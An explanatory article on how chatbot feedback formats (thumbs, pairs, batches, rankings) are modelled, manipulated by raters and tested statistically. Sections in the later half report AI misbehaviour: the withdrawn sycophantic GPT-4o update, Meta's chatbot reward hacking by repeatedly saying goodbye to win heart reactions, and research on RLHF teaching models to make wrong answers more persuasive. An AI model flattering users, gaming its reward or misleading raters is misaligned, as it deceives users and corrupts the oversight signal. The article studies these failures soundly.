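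If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF separately for each one. If they do overlap, a user might be both a programmer and a beginner, and those two groups might need different policies. Splitting users by every combination of K groups can create 2ᴷ small datasets. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead trains one policy that takes a user's groups into account, using one comparison per user. With enough data, the policy's distortion within every group is at most D, relative to the best single policy for that group. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users.

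The guarantee improves when group members want the same thing. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite response, and the penalty allows the chatbot to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Knowing which group each rater belongs to doesn't improve the worst case if the groups are unrelated to preferences.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF. This shows that the method can use real differences in taste, but the simulated comparisons followed the model the theory assumes, and a chatbot has far more than four possible responses.

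### When near-copies change the scores

Pairwise comparisons avoid the vote splitting that affects picks from a batch, but a response's Borda score still depends on which others it is compared with. In Xing's example, B leads A by 64 percent to 60. If the developer adds B′, a near-copy of B that ties with it, B's average falls to (40 + 88 + 50) ÷ 3 = 59 percent. A's stays at 60, so A now ranks first. Adding a near-copy of C instead would raise B's average to 72 percent.

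Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If B and B′ each get half of B's old weight, B ranks first again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with a small penalty on large scores, adding a sufficiently close copy of a response barely changes the scores.

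The remedy depends on how the developer measures closeness. The proof assumes that similar responses have similar win rates, but two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose could have very different ones. If the measure treated them as near-copies, the remedy would reduce the weight of an important comparison. Near-copies can also affect NLHF, however close they are, although exact copies don't.

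### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

When Bradley-Terry fitting can set each response's score independently, it never ranks a response below one that everyone likes less. A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so it can lose this property. In 2024, Ge and a different group of colleagues proved that this can happen in models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

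Suppose the score is a × formality + b × accuracy. Every rater likes accuracy, but 30 percent like formality and 70 percent dislike it. All of them care more about formality than accuracy, and they always choose the response they prefer.

| How the first response differs from the second | Share who choose the first | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units more formal | 30% | 1,000 |
| 1 unit more formal and 1 unit more accurate | 30% | 1,000 |
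| 1 unit more accurate | 100% | 100 |

The fitted weights are −0.31 for formality and −0.28 for accuracy, so the model predicts that the more accurate response in the last row will win only 43 percent of the time. The first row keeps the formality weight small, because a 3-unit difference there produces only a 70-30 split. That weight is too small to explain the same split over a 1-unit difference, so the accuracy weight becomes negative to account for the rest. The problem isn't a missing feature, since a weighted sum of these features could represent each rater's own preferences perfectly.

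Making the reward model somewhat more flexible may not help, since Halpern and colleagues report the same failure in richer models. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, propose changing the data instead. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, weighted-sum models respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. In the example, adding 1,000 comparisons in which the more formal response is 1 unit less accurate would be enough. These would cancel the second row's effect on the accuracy weight, and the unanimous comparisons would then make that weight positive.

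Real data can't cover every direction evenly when a reward model has thousands of features. A developer can still check for qualities that always appear together and test the trained model on pairs that everyone agrees about.

### For and against compromise

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring responses that are broadly acceptable over those that divide people. That can be an advantage when everyone must receive the same response. In the example of 100 raters, B is worth at least 3 to everyone, while A is worth 0 or 1 to 60 of them. Choosing B over A lowers average utility by only 6 percent. But Borda doesn't measure how strongly people object. In the second population above, A wins even though a quarter of people strongly prefer B.

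Compromise can also produce bland responses. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of user judge summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary narrowly wins on Borda score, although its average utility is a quarter lower and most users would be only mildly pleased with it. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF would still train the chatbot to write medium summaries every time.

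Borda's dependence on the choice of rivals is harder to defend, because the way a developer collects data can change the winner. Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to estimate utilities for different groups of respondents. Changing how often each answer appeared as a rival could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The other 80 percent of rankings stayed the same regardless of how often each rival appeared.

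## How raters and trained models can skew the feedback

A developer can change the winner by choosing different responses to compare, and raters can change it by giving labels that don't match their preferences. In the example of 100 raters, A wins the best-of-three vote with 40 picks, against 35 for C and 25 for B. B's 25 supporters value C at 6 and A at 1, so they would be better off if C won. C wins if at least six of them pick it instead of B.

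Raters can use similar tactics with thumbs. When the threshold is 5, C wins with 60 approvals. A's 40 supporters value C at 0 and B at 3. If they all approved B as well as A, B would win with 65 approvals, and B needs at least 36 of them to do this. These ballots are still sincere in Brams and Fishburn's sense, but under the threshold model the approvals of B are false labels that make B look better than it is. These raters lower their thresholds on purpose, though thresholds also drift by accident.

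When raters rank responses, a rater can hurt a strong rival to their favorite by placing it last. Suppose five raters rank three responses, with 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. These points give the same order as the Borda score.

| Rankings the raters report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: three report A, B, C and two report B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
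| B's two supporters switch to B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| A's three supporters then switch to A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |

In the last row, C finishes ahead of B although every rater likes C least. Fitting Plackett-Luce wouldn't protect the developer, because when B's supporters lie, A's estimated strength falls from 0.60 to 0.32 and B's rises from 0.40 to 0.53.

The lie works on paired comparisons too. If all pairs are equally common, B's supporters only have to claim to prefer C to A. That cuts A's average win rate from 80 to 60 percent and leaves B's at 70. An and Du warn that annotators become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their labels. But to benefit from a lie, an annotator has to predict roughly how the others will answer, which may be difficult for someone who sees a tiny share of the prompts.

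### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers

A rule for combining labels is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that turn everyone's rankings into a single winner without using chance. If at least three responses can win and raters may hold any ranking, such a rule is strategyproof only if it always picks the same rater's favorite.

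The theorem doesn't apply when only two responses can win. A majority vote between A and B is strategyproof, so a rater has no reason to lie about a pair if the result affects nothing else. The incentive to lie appears when the developer combines that pair with others.

The theorem also doesn't apply to some kinds of preferences. Suppose responses differ only in length, and every rater likes a response less the further it is from her ideal length. Choosing the median of the reported ideals is then strategyproof. A rater whose ideal is shorter than the median can move the median only by reporting an ideal longer than it, which makes her worse off.

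The theorem doesn't directly cover thumbs, because they aren't rankings, but Gibbard proved a broader result that applies to any kind of label. Rules that use chance are an exception. For example, a developer could pick one rater at random and follow her choice, which gives nobody a reason to lie. This exception matters for chatbots, which often vary their responses to the same prompt. The theorem shows only that lying sometimes helps a rater, not how often it helps or whether real raters would notice.

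### What honesty costs

A reward model may infer how much raters care about qualities such as accuracy and kindness, so raters can exaggerate that too. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) construct a case with two raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the version below, one cares only about accuracy and the other only about kindness. The developer chooses the response with the higher total utility.

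| Response | Accuracy | Kindness | True total | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The rater who cares about accuracy answers as if she disliked kindness as much as the other rater likes it. Kindness then cancels out and B wins. Her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater who lies like this can, in the worst case, eliminate almost all the utility an existing method would otherwise achieve. But with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one that fully protects against such lies, can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average utility, which is 1 percent for 100 raters. The proof turns the training problem into an election, where a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed responses,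 and everyone else may strongly dislike the result.

They therefore propose a method that leaves only a small incentive to lie:

1. Estimate each rater's weights for the features of a response from her own comparisons.
2. Work out a margin of error around each rater's weights.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters. Because of the margins of error, this gives a range of possible medians.
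4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable weights in that range.

Using the median limits how much a rater can change the result by exaggerating. If five raters' weights for kindness are 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, the mean and the median are both 0.5. If the rater with weight 0 pretends that hers is −10, the mean falls to −1.5 but the median stays at 0.5. Errors in estimating the weights leave some room for manipulation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater.

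This method needs a lot of data. One part of its possible loss is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of labels from each, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many labels from each to keep that part constant. The developer must also know who gave each label, and the chatbot must be able to vary each feature independently of the others.

The guarantee also relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of raters grows, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. In the population where three quarters of raters prefer A by 1 and one quarter prefer B by 4, the median favors A although B has the higher average utility. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* also provides only partial protection, limiting how much a group can gain by misreporting.

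In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a chatbot that chooses between two responses at a time. They prove that holding a separate vote on each choice is strategyproof. Only the direction of a vote counts, so nobody gains by exaggerating. One version of this rule lets a randomly drawn rater decide each choice, and a single model can reproduce its average results, at least approximately.

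Such votes don't account for how strongly people feel. In the lopsided population, a majority vote would choose A every time, and a random rater would choose it 75 percent of the time. Both do worse on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of following a random rater has no limit. Such extreme conflicts didn't arise in their four datasets of real preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, so the loss there was modest.

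They also show that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in their setting if raters always choose the response they prefer. Lying works in the five-rater example because the developer uses only the response with the highest score, so B's supporters never suffer for claiming to prefer C to A. If the chatbot sometimes had to choose between C and A, their lie would make it choose C more often, though they prefer A. Noisy raters can benefit from exaggerating even in this setting. Someone who would honestly choose A over B 73 percent of the time can pull the chatbot further toward A by choosing it every time.

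### Paying raters for care

Paid annotators may care less about what the chatbot writes than about finishing quickly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who considers some pairs carefully and labels the rest by tossing a coin. A developer could look for carelessness by comparing the annotator's labels with an expert's, or by giving the annotator some pairs twice and checking whether she gives the same labels.

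The table shows the result each check would give if the responses were close in quality. Careful annotators and experts each choose the more popular response 60 percent of the time, and a careful annotator repeats her own label 95 percent of the time.

| Check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert | 52.0% | 51.6% |
| Agreement with her own earlier label | 95% | 86% |

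The expert check barely distinguishes the two annotators, because even careful people often disagree about close pairs. For three real datasets, Liu and colleagues calculate that a developer would need to inspect 100 to 500 of each annotator's labels to make the risk of misjudging that annotator reasonably small. The calculation assumes the best case, in which the checker knows the true preference probabilities. Far fewer labels were needed for a fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear.

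Repeating questions is a less effective check on raters if careful people are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated only 74 percent of even their "much better" judgments after three days. If that is typical of careful work, the figures in the bottom row become 74 and 69 percent. A careless rater can also pass the check by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response.

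Liu and colleagues then compare paying annotators a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with their rate of agreement. As the number of checks grows, both approach what the developer could achieve by observing care directly, but rising pay does so faster. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the remaining shortfall by a factor of about 100 for rising pay and about 14 for the bonus. A bonus gives annotators little reason to improve once they are safely above the threshold.

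Dropping inconsistent raters instead of paying them to improve can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped such raters, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose paying raters according to each other's answers, which requires neither experts nor repeated questions. Suppose Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cleo compares C with A. If Ana chooses A, her pay depends on the other two:

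- She gains a point if Ben prefers C to B, and loses a point if he doesn't.
- She loses a point if Cleo prefers C to A, and gains a point if she doesn't.

If Ana chooses B, her gains and losses are swapped. The scheme works because a third response is more likely to beat a bad response than to beat a good one. With Bradley-Terry utilities of 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B, Ana gains 0.49 points on average if she chooses A and loses 0.49 if she chooses B.

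Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each rater when the others are honest. If all raters use the same strategy, none pays them more than honesty, though reversing every label pays the same. In tests on preferences for sushi and music, honesty paid better than lying, even though the data didn't perfectly fit the theory.

The proof assumes all raters have noisy impressions of the same utilities. A rater who knows her taste is unusual could earn more by guessing what the majority prefers, so the scheme may hide disagreement that the developer wants to measure.

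Money may not deter raters from giving dishonest feedback if they care more about how the chatbot behaves. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a system that adjusts workers' influence over many rounds, aiming to give honest workers more long-term influence or pay.

Users of a public chatbot are usually unpaid, so the developer can only decide how far to trust their feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests showing them responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and treating a preference for the stronger one as a sign of reliable labels. This could detect random clicking, but it would also discount users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

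### The GPT-4o update

Honest labels can also cause problems, because training pushes a model toward whatever earns a good label. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

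OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward flattery but wasn't its only cause. It also saw memory make flattery worse in some cases. The company still considers the thumbs signal often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI didn't report testing the same update without that signal, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery the signal caused.

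An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users who rate a response right after reading it can't yet know whether its advice will turn out well.

Some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its user trial had gone well, and the company had no launch test specifically for flattery. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. It changed the model's instructions that night and later restored the old version. The company then committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when user metrics look good.

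### Training on heart emojis

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report a more controlled test at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a response with a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, and do so about once per 1,000 responses. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions from a million examples, 10 percent of which had a heart. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, whether the user disliked it or just didn't click.

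They then trained three versions of a chatbot on separate scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, varying only the weight on the Love score. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on the Love score | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
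| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain amounts to about 1.28 hearts per 1,000 responses instead of 1, and the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. The chatbot became more cheerful, and reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

The goodbyes are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

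The Love score had looked reliable in earlier checks, where its correlation with changes in the actual rate of Love reactions was 0.95 across ten previous versions of the chatbot. But Meta hadn't trained those versions to maximize the score, so they hadn't been rewarded for exploiting its weaknesses. Meta had also chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return, but training a chatbot to earn more hearts won't necessarily bring more people back, especially if it keeps ending conversations.

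The lack of paired responses probably wasn't the main problem. In a separate test, Han and colleagues took a dataset of comparisons and kept one response from each pair. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3 percent less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs. But that test used annotators' judgments of helpfulness, and users give hearts for other reasons.

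### Persuasive but wrong

If raters can't easily check an answer, a model can earn better labels by making its mistakes more convincing. Suppose a chatbot is right 60 percent of the time, and raters approve 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 66 percent. If it learns to defend wrong answers so well that raters approve 60 percent of them, its approval rate rises to 78 percent, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 18 to 31 percent.

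*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen et al., 2024) documented this problem. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) cites that paper as evidence that RLHF can make models more persuasive without making them more correct.

Meta's later experiment showed a similar weakness in users' reactions. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also tended to penalize appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for turning them down. They didn't test whether training on the reward model made the chatbot less accurate, but such training would do little to encourage accuracy.

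### What sways an AI judge

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem, and the feedback format affects how serious it is. Tripathi and colleagues tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. The judges compared responses in pairs and also scored each response separately from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the losing response in a new tone, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes, and the judges evaluated the responses again.

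| Change to the losing response | Verdict changed, pairs | Verdict changed, separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More complex and wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering and polite | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Some pairs were probably so close that any rewrite could have changed the verdict. That would affect both formats, though, so it doesn't easily explain why comparisons changed nearly four times as often.

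Comparing responses seems to make judges look for a difference even when there isn't one that matters. In another test, judges assessed only how well two responses followed formatting instructions, and both followed them perfectly. When the judges scored each response separately, the scores were equal 85 to 93 percent of the time. When they compared the two directly, they declared a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time, although the question allowed ties.

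The judges could tell good responses from bad ones on this scale, even though they gave so many equal scores. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by pairing a response that followed every instruction with one that broke one to three of them. When the worse response sounded more assertive, the judges still identified the better one if they scored each separately. Their comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse response broke only one or two instructions.

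This weakness can distort leaderboards. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on separate scores. A developer who trains a chatbot on an AI judge's comparisons might teach it to sound confident. But these results come from AI judges using a seven-point scale, so they don't establish that people giving a thumbs up or down would be equally hard to distract.

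The other responses in a batch can also affect how AI judges rank a pair. Tripathi and colleagues asked two Llama 3 models to rank three responses, then replaced one of them. This reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 percent of cases, depending on the model and the position of the replaced response.

### How far one dishonest label reaches

Each format gives raters and developers different ways to influence the result.

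| Format | Who sets the threshold | Who supplies the rivals | What one dishonest label can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The rater, privately | Nobody, though earlier responses may shape her expectations | The approval rate of one response |
| Better of two | Nobody | The developer, or the model that writes the responses | The win rates of two responses, in opposite directions |
| Best of a batch | Nobody, unless raters can reject the whole batch | The developer or the model | One pick, from the rater's true favorite to another response |
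| Full ranking | Nobody, unless the ranking includes a "good enough" marker | The developer or the model | The position of every response in the batch |

A false ranking can do the most damage because it contains many comparisons. Moving a rival response from second place to last among nine reverses seven comparisons, and inverting the whole ranking reverses all 36. A false thumbs-up or thumbs-down changes only one response's total, but the developer can't easily detect it because a rater with a lenient or strict threshold could have given the same label honestly.

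The other formats give more power to whoever supplies the competing responses. A developer can raise a response's average win rate by comparing it with weaker ones, or split the picks that a strong competitor would get by adding a near-copy of that competitor.

The effect of one label also depends on how many others the developer has. If 100 people judge the same response, one false label changes its approval rate by one percentage point. If only one user sees the response, the false label is the only direct evidence about it, and a reward model may apply the same mistake to similar responses. Knowing who gave each label helps a developer limit any one person's influence, for example by using medians, but it doesn't help when most raters honestly prefer to be flattered.

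## Checking a format's assumptions against the data

A developer who analyzes honest, careful labels with the wrong model can still draw wrong conclusions. Each model makes predictions that the labels can contradict, so the developer can test a model before relying on its scores.

| Labels | What to collect | Sign of failure | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Many labels for all three pairs among three responses | The two triple products differ | Check transitivity and look for groups of raters |
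| Best picks | Picks from a batch and from smaller sets drawn from it | The odds between two responses change | Remove near-copies or model the effect of the batch |
| Thumbs | Ratings of the same anchor responses by every group and at every date | Approval of the anchors shifts | Correct for the threshold and drop anchors that shift on their own |
| Rankings | Rankings and separate best picks for one batch | First places and picks differ | Record how raters build their rankings |
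| Two formats | Both formats from the same raters, plus repeats | More reversals between formats than within one | Stop pooling the formats |

When a test compares groups of labels, the developer should assign raters to the groups at random. Otherwise a difference between raters could look like a failure of the model.

### The triple-product test

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over B are the ratio of their weights. If we multiply the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, every weight cancels and the result is 1. The win rates must therefore satisfy

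P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

In the example of 100 raters, the left side is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.156 and the right side is 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.084, so no Bradley-Terry scores can produce these win rates.

When three different raters judge one pair each, the chance of a cycle in a given direction is the product of the three choice probabilities. Bradley-Terry allows such cycles, but it requires the cycle with A over B, B over C and C over A to be exactly as likely as the reverse.

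Measured win rates are estimates, so the two products will never match exactly. A convenient test statistic is the logarithm of their ratio, which is 0.62 here. With 100 labels per pair, all from different raters, its standard error is 0.36, so chance could explain the gap. The developer would need about 260 labels per pair for an 80 percent chance of detecting this failure at the usual 5 percent significance level. With more than three responses, if the condition holds for every triple that includes one particular response, it holds for all the other triples too, so only those that include that response need testing.

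A test can fail for several reasons. Raters may favor whichever response comes first, and randomizing the order doesn't fully correct for this. The noise may have a different shape than assumed, or raters may have different tastes. Transitivity tests help narrow down the cause.

### Three degrees of transitivity

Suppose one response beats a second at least half the time, and the second beats a third at least half the time. Transitivity conditions set a minimum for how often the first beats the third. In the example, B beats C 65 percent of the time, C beats A 60 percent, and B beats A 60 percent.

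| Condition | Minimum win rate of B over A | Holds in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | Yes |
| Moderate | 60%, the smaller of the other two rates | Yes, just |
| Strong | 65%, the larger of the other two rates | No |

If weak transitivity fails, the majority preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that three raters with consistent but different rankings can produce such a cycle, and that no reward model can match every majority in it. The developer must either accept some wrong predictions or use a method that doesn't need a single score, such as Nash learning.

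Strong transitivity holds whenever each response has one utility and every judgment adds independent noise of the same kind. Thurstone's simplest model satisfies it but fails the triple-product test. If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, his model predicts that A beats C 99.5 percent of the time, while Bradley-Terry predicts 98.8 percent. A dataset that fails only the triple-product test may still fit a model with one utility per response and a different noise distribution.

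Failures of strong transitivity are usually explained by mixed tastes or by pairs that are unusually hard to compare. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent. Difficulty comparing chocolate with fruit could explain these figures, but so could mixed tastes in a population where everyone has a fixed ranking. The figures would be the same if 58 percent ranked KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3 percent ranked KitKat first and M&M's last, 23 percent ranked fruit snacks first and M&M's last, and 16 percent ranked fruit snacks first and KitKat last.

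Mixed tastes can't explain every pattern of choices. If 90 percent of people prefer A to B and 90 percent prefer B to C, at least 80 percent hold both preferences and so must prefer A to C. A rate of 60 percent would mean that something about that particular pair affects the choice. Si developed a statistical test based on this kind of limit and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment on judging similar images. In both, mixed tastes explained the failures of strong transitivity well, without assuming that some pairs were harder to compare than others.

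A developer who finds such a failure should therefore ask some raters about all three pairs. If each rater is consistent, separate scores for different groups will probably help more than a new noise model.

### How often transitivity fails

AI judges often fail strong transitivity even when only one model supplies the labels. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to compare every pair among 50 jokes, and did the same for moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. For each triple, they measured how far the win rate fell below the minimum that strong transitivity requires. That shortfall would be 5 percentage points in the example of 100 raters.

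Chance alone creates some shortfalls, so Chawla and colleagues simulated choices in which win rates depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates, without assuming a particular curve relating the two. The shortfalls in the real data were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. They remained significant when the researchers looked at one prompt wording and one presentation order at a time, so neither wording nor order can fully explain them.

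A mixture of several Bradley-Terry scales often predicted new choices better than one scale did. A developer who asks one AI judge the same question many times therefore can't assume that the answers vary around a single scale. This result doesn't prove that a model contains several sets of values, and Chawla and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Complete cycles are less common. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7 percent of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25 percent of all triples. That percentage would be higher without the triples the study classes as untestable because one answer has already won twice.

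Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used a broader measure that also counts inconsistent ties and verdicts that change when the two answers are swapped. Judges compared every pair of six answers to each question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The measure is the smallest number of these verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. The table compares the most consistent of 13 AI judges with 20 graduate students, who judged answers to a sample of 50 questions.

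| Answers | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|
| From six models of different ability | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| All from one model | 4.1 | 6.5 |

Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so disagreement between students counts as inconsistency, and their figures aren't directly comparable with the model's. But both the students and the model were much less consistent when the answers were close in quality, as answers usually are when a developer samples them all from the chatbot it is training.

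One response to cycles is to delete the labels that cause them. *ELSPR* (2025) did this with an AI judge's training data, which reduced the judge's intransitive preferences by 13.78 percent and raised its agreement with people by 0.6 percent. Deleting human labels is riskier, because a cycle across raters may reflect real disagreement, and removing it means choosing which raters' preferences to ignore.

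### Comparing pairs with batches

A developer can test independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the logit model for best picks requires, by comparing the odds between two responses when raters see only those two and when they see them in a larger batch. In the example, when raters see only A and C, 40 choose A and 60 choose C. In the batch of three, 40 choose A and 35 choose C. The odds of A over C rise from 0.67 to 1.14 because adding B takes picks only from C.

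This failure is also hard to detect with little data. If different raters judge the pair and the batch, the developer needs about 260 labels of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

A developer with picks from many overlapping batches can test them all together. Seshadri and colleagues fit the logit and their model of context effects to the same picks, then calculate

D = 2 × (log-likelihood of the context model − log-likelihood of the logit)

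If independence holds and there is enough data, D follows a chi-squared distribution with n(n − 2) degrees of freedom, where n is the number of responses. In simulations with six options, this test wrongly rejected independence slightly less than 5 percent of the time, as intended. A test against a model that allowed each batch to have any effect wrongly rejected independence far too often in small and medium samples, because the model had too many parameters to estimate.

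Seshadri and colleagues applied their test to 5,029 choices of how to commute in the San Francisco area and 3,157 choices of how to travel to a shopping center, and rejected independence with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. The context model also predicted new choices better, so the failure of independence matters in practice. But the options travelers had depended partly on who they were. Someone who can't drive to work may also have different tastes from someone who can, which could make the odds change even if the options had no effect. Assigning batches to raters at random avoids this problem.

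If the test fails because of near-copies, removing them may be enough. Otherwise the developer can fit a model with context effects, or use the scores only for batches like those the raters saw.

### Regularity and the Block-Marschak inequalities

When independence fails, some other random utility model may still fit. *Regularity* tests the whole family by requiring that adding a response never raises another response's share of picks. In the example, adding B to the pair of A and C leaves A at 40 percent and lowers C from 60 to 35 percent. Adding A to B and C, or C to A and B, doesn't raise any share either, so regularity holds even though independence fails.

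Regularity belongs to a larger set of conditions named after H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak. Each *Block-Marschak inequality* calculates the share of people who must have a certain kind of ranking and requires that share not to be negative. For three responses, one of them is

P(C over A) − P(C best of three) ≥ 0

The left side is the share of people who like B best, C second and A least, because they would pick C over A but wouldn't pick it from the full batch. In the example, it is 60 − 35 = 25 percent, which matches B's 25 supporters. The attraction effect would make such a share negative, because adding an inferior response would raise the percentage of people who pick C instead of lowering it.

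With three responses, regularity implies all the other inequalities, but with four, the others can fail even when regularity holds. Suppose A gets the following shares.

| Batch | A's share |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A, B and C | 35% |
| A, B and D | 35% |
| A, B, C and D | 5% |

A's share never rises when the batch grows, so these figures satisfy regularity. But adding C alone lowers A's share from 60 to 35 percent, and so does adding D alone. If people have fixed utilities, adding both can lower it by at most 50 points, to 10 percent. A's share with both is 5 percent, which violates the inequality 60 − 35 − 35 + 5 ≥ 0, since the left side is −5.

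The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that if choices satisfy all these inequalities, some random utility model fits them exactly. But checking every inequality requires picks from every possible batch of two or more responses. Four responses form 11 such batches, and nine form 502. A developer can more easily check regularity just for additions that seem likely to violate it, such as a slightly worse version of one response.

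### Anchors for thumbs

A developer can check whether thresholds differ by having every group of raters judge the same set of fixed responses, called *anchors*. *Rating the Raters* used 70 social media comments this way, each with more than 200 sets of human ratings. It fixed the comments' scores at the values from the human ratings in order to estimate the severity of new AI raters.

For a chatbot, suppose two random samples of users rate the same four anchors in March and September.

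| Anchor | Thumbs up, March | Thumbs up, September | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 88% | 73% | −1.0 |
| Recipe | 73% | 50% | −1.0 |
| Short program | 50% | 27% | −1.0 |
| Travel advice | 73% | 12% | −3.0 |

The log-odds for three anchors fell by 1, which suggests that users' thresholds rose by 1. The developer should add 1 to September's log-odds before comparing them with March's. The travel advice fell by 2 more than the others, perhaps because it had gone out of date. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*, which means that two groups respond differently to an item even after we account for their overall severity. The developer should drop the travel advice from the anchors and investigate it. With 200 ratings of each anchor at each date, the standard error of each change would be about 0.2 to 0.3, which is small enough to detect these shifts.

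Comparing raters works the same way. Anchors can also reveal the different readings of "helpful" that Ghafouri and colleagues warn about. Raters who take it to mean informative will judge an accurate but cold answer more helpful, and a kind but vague one less helpful, than raters who take it to mean supportive.

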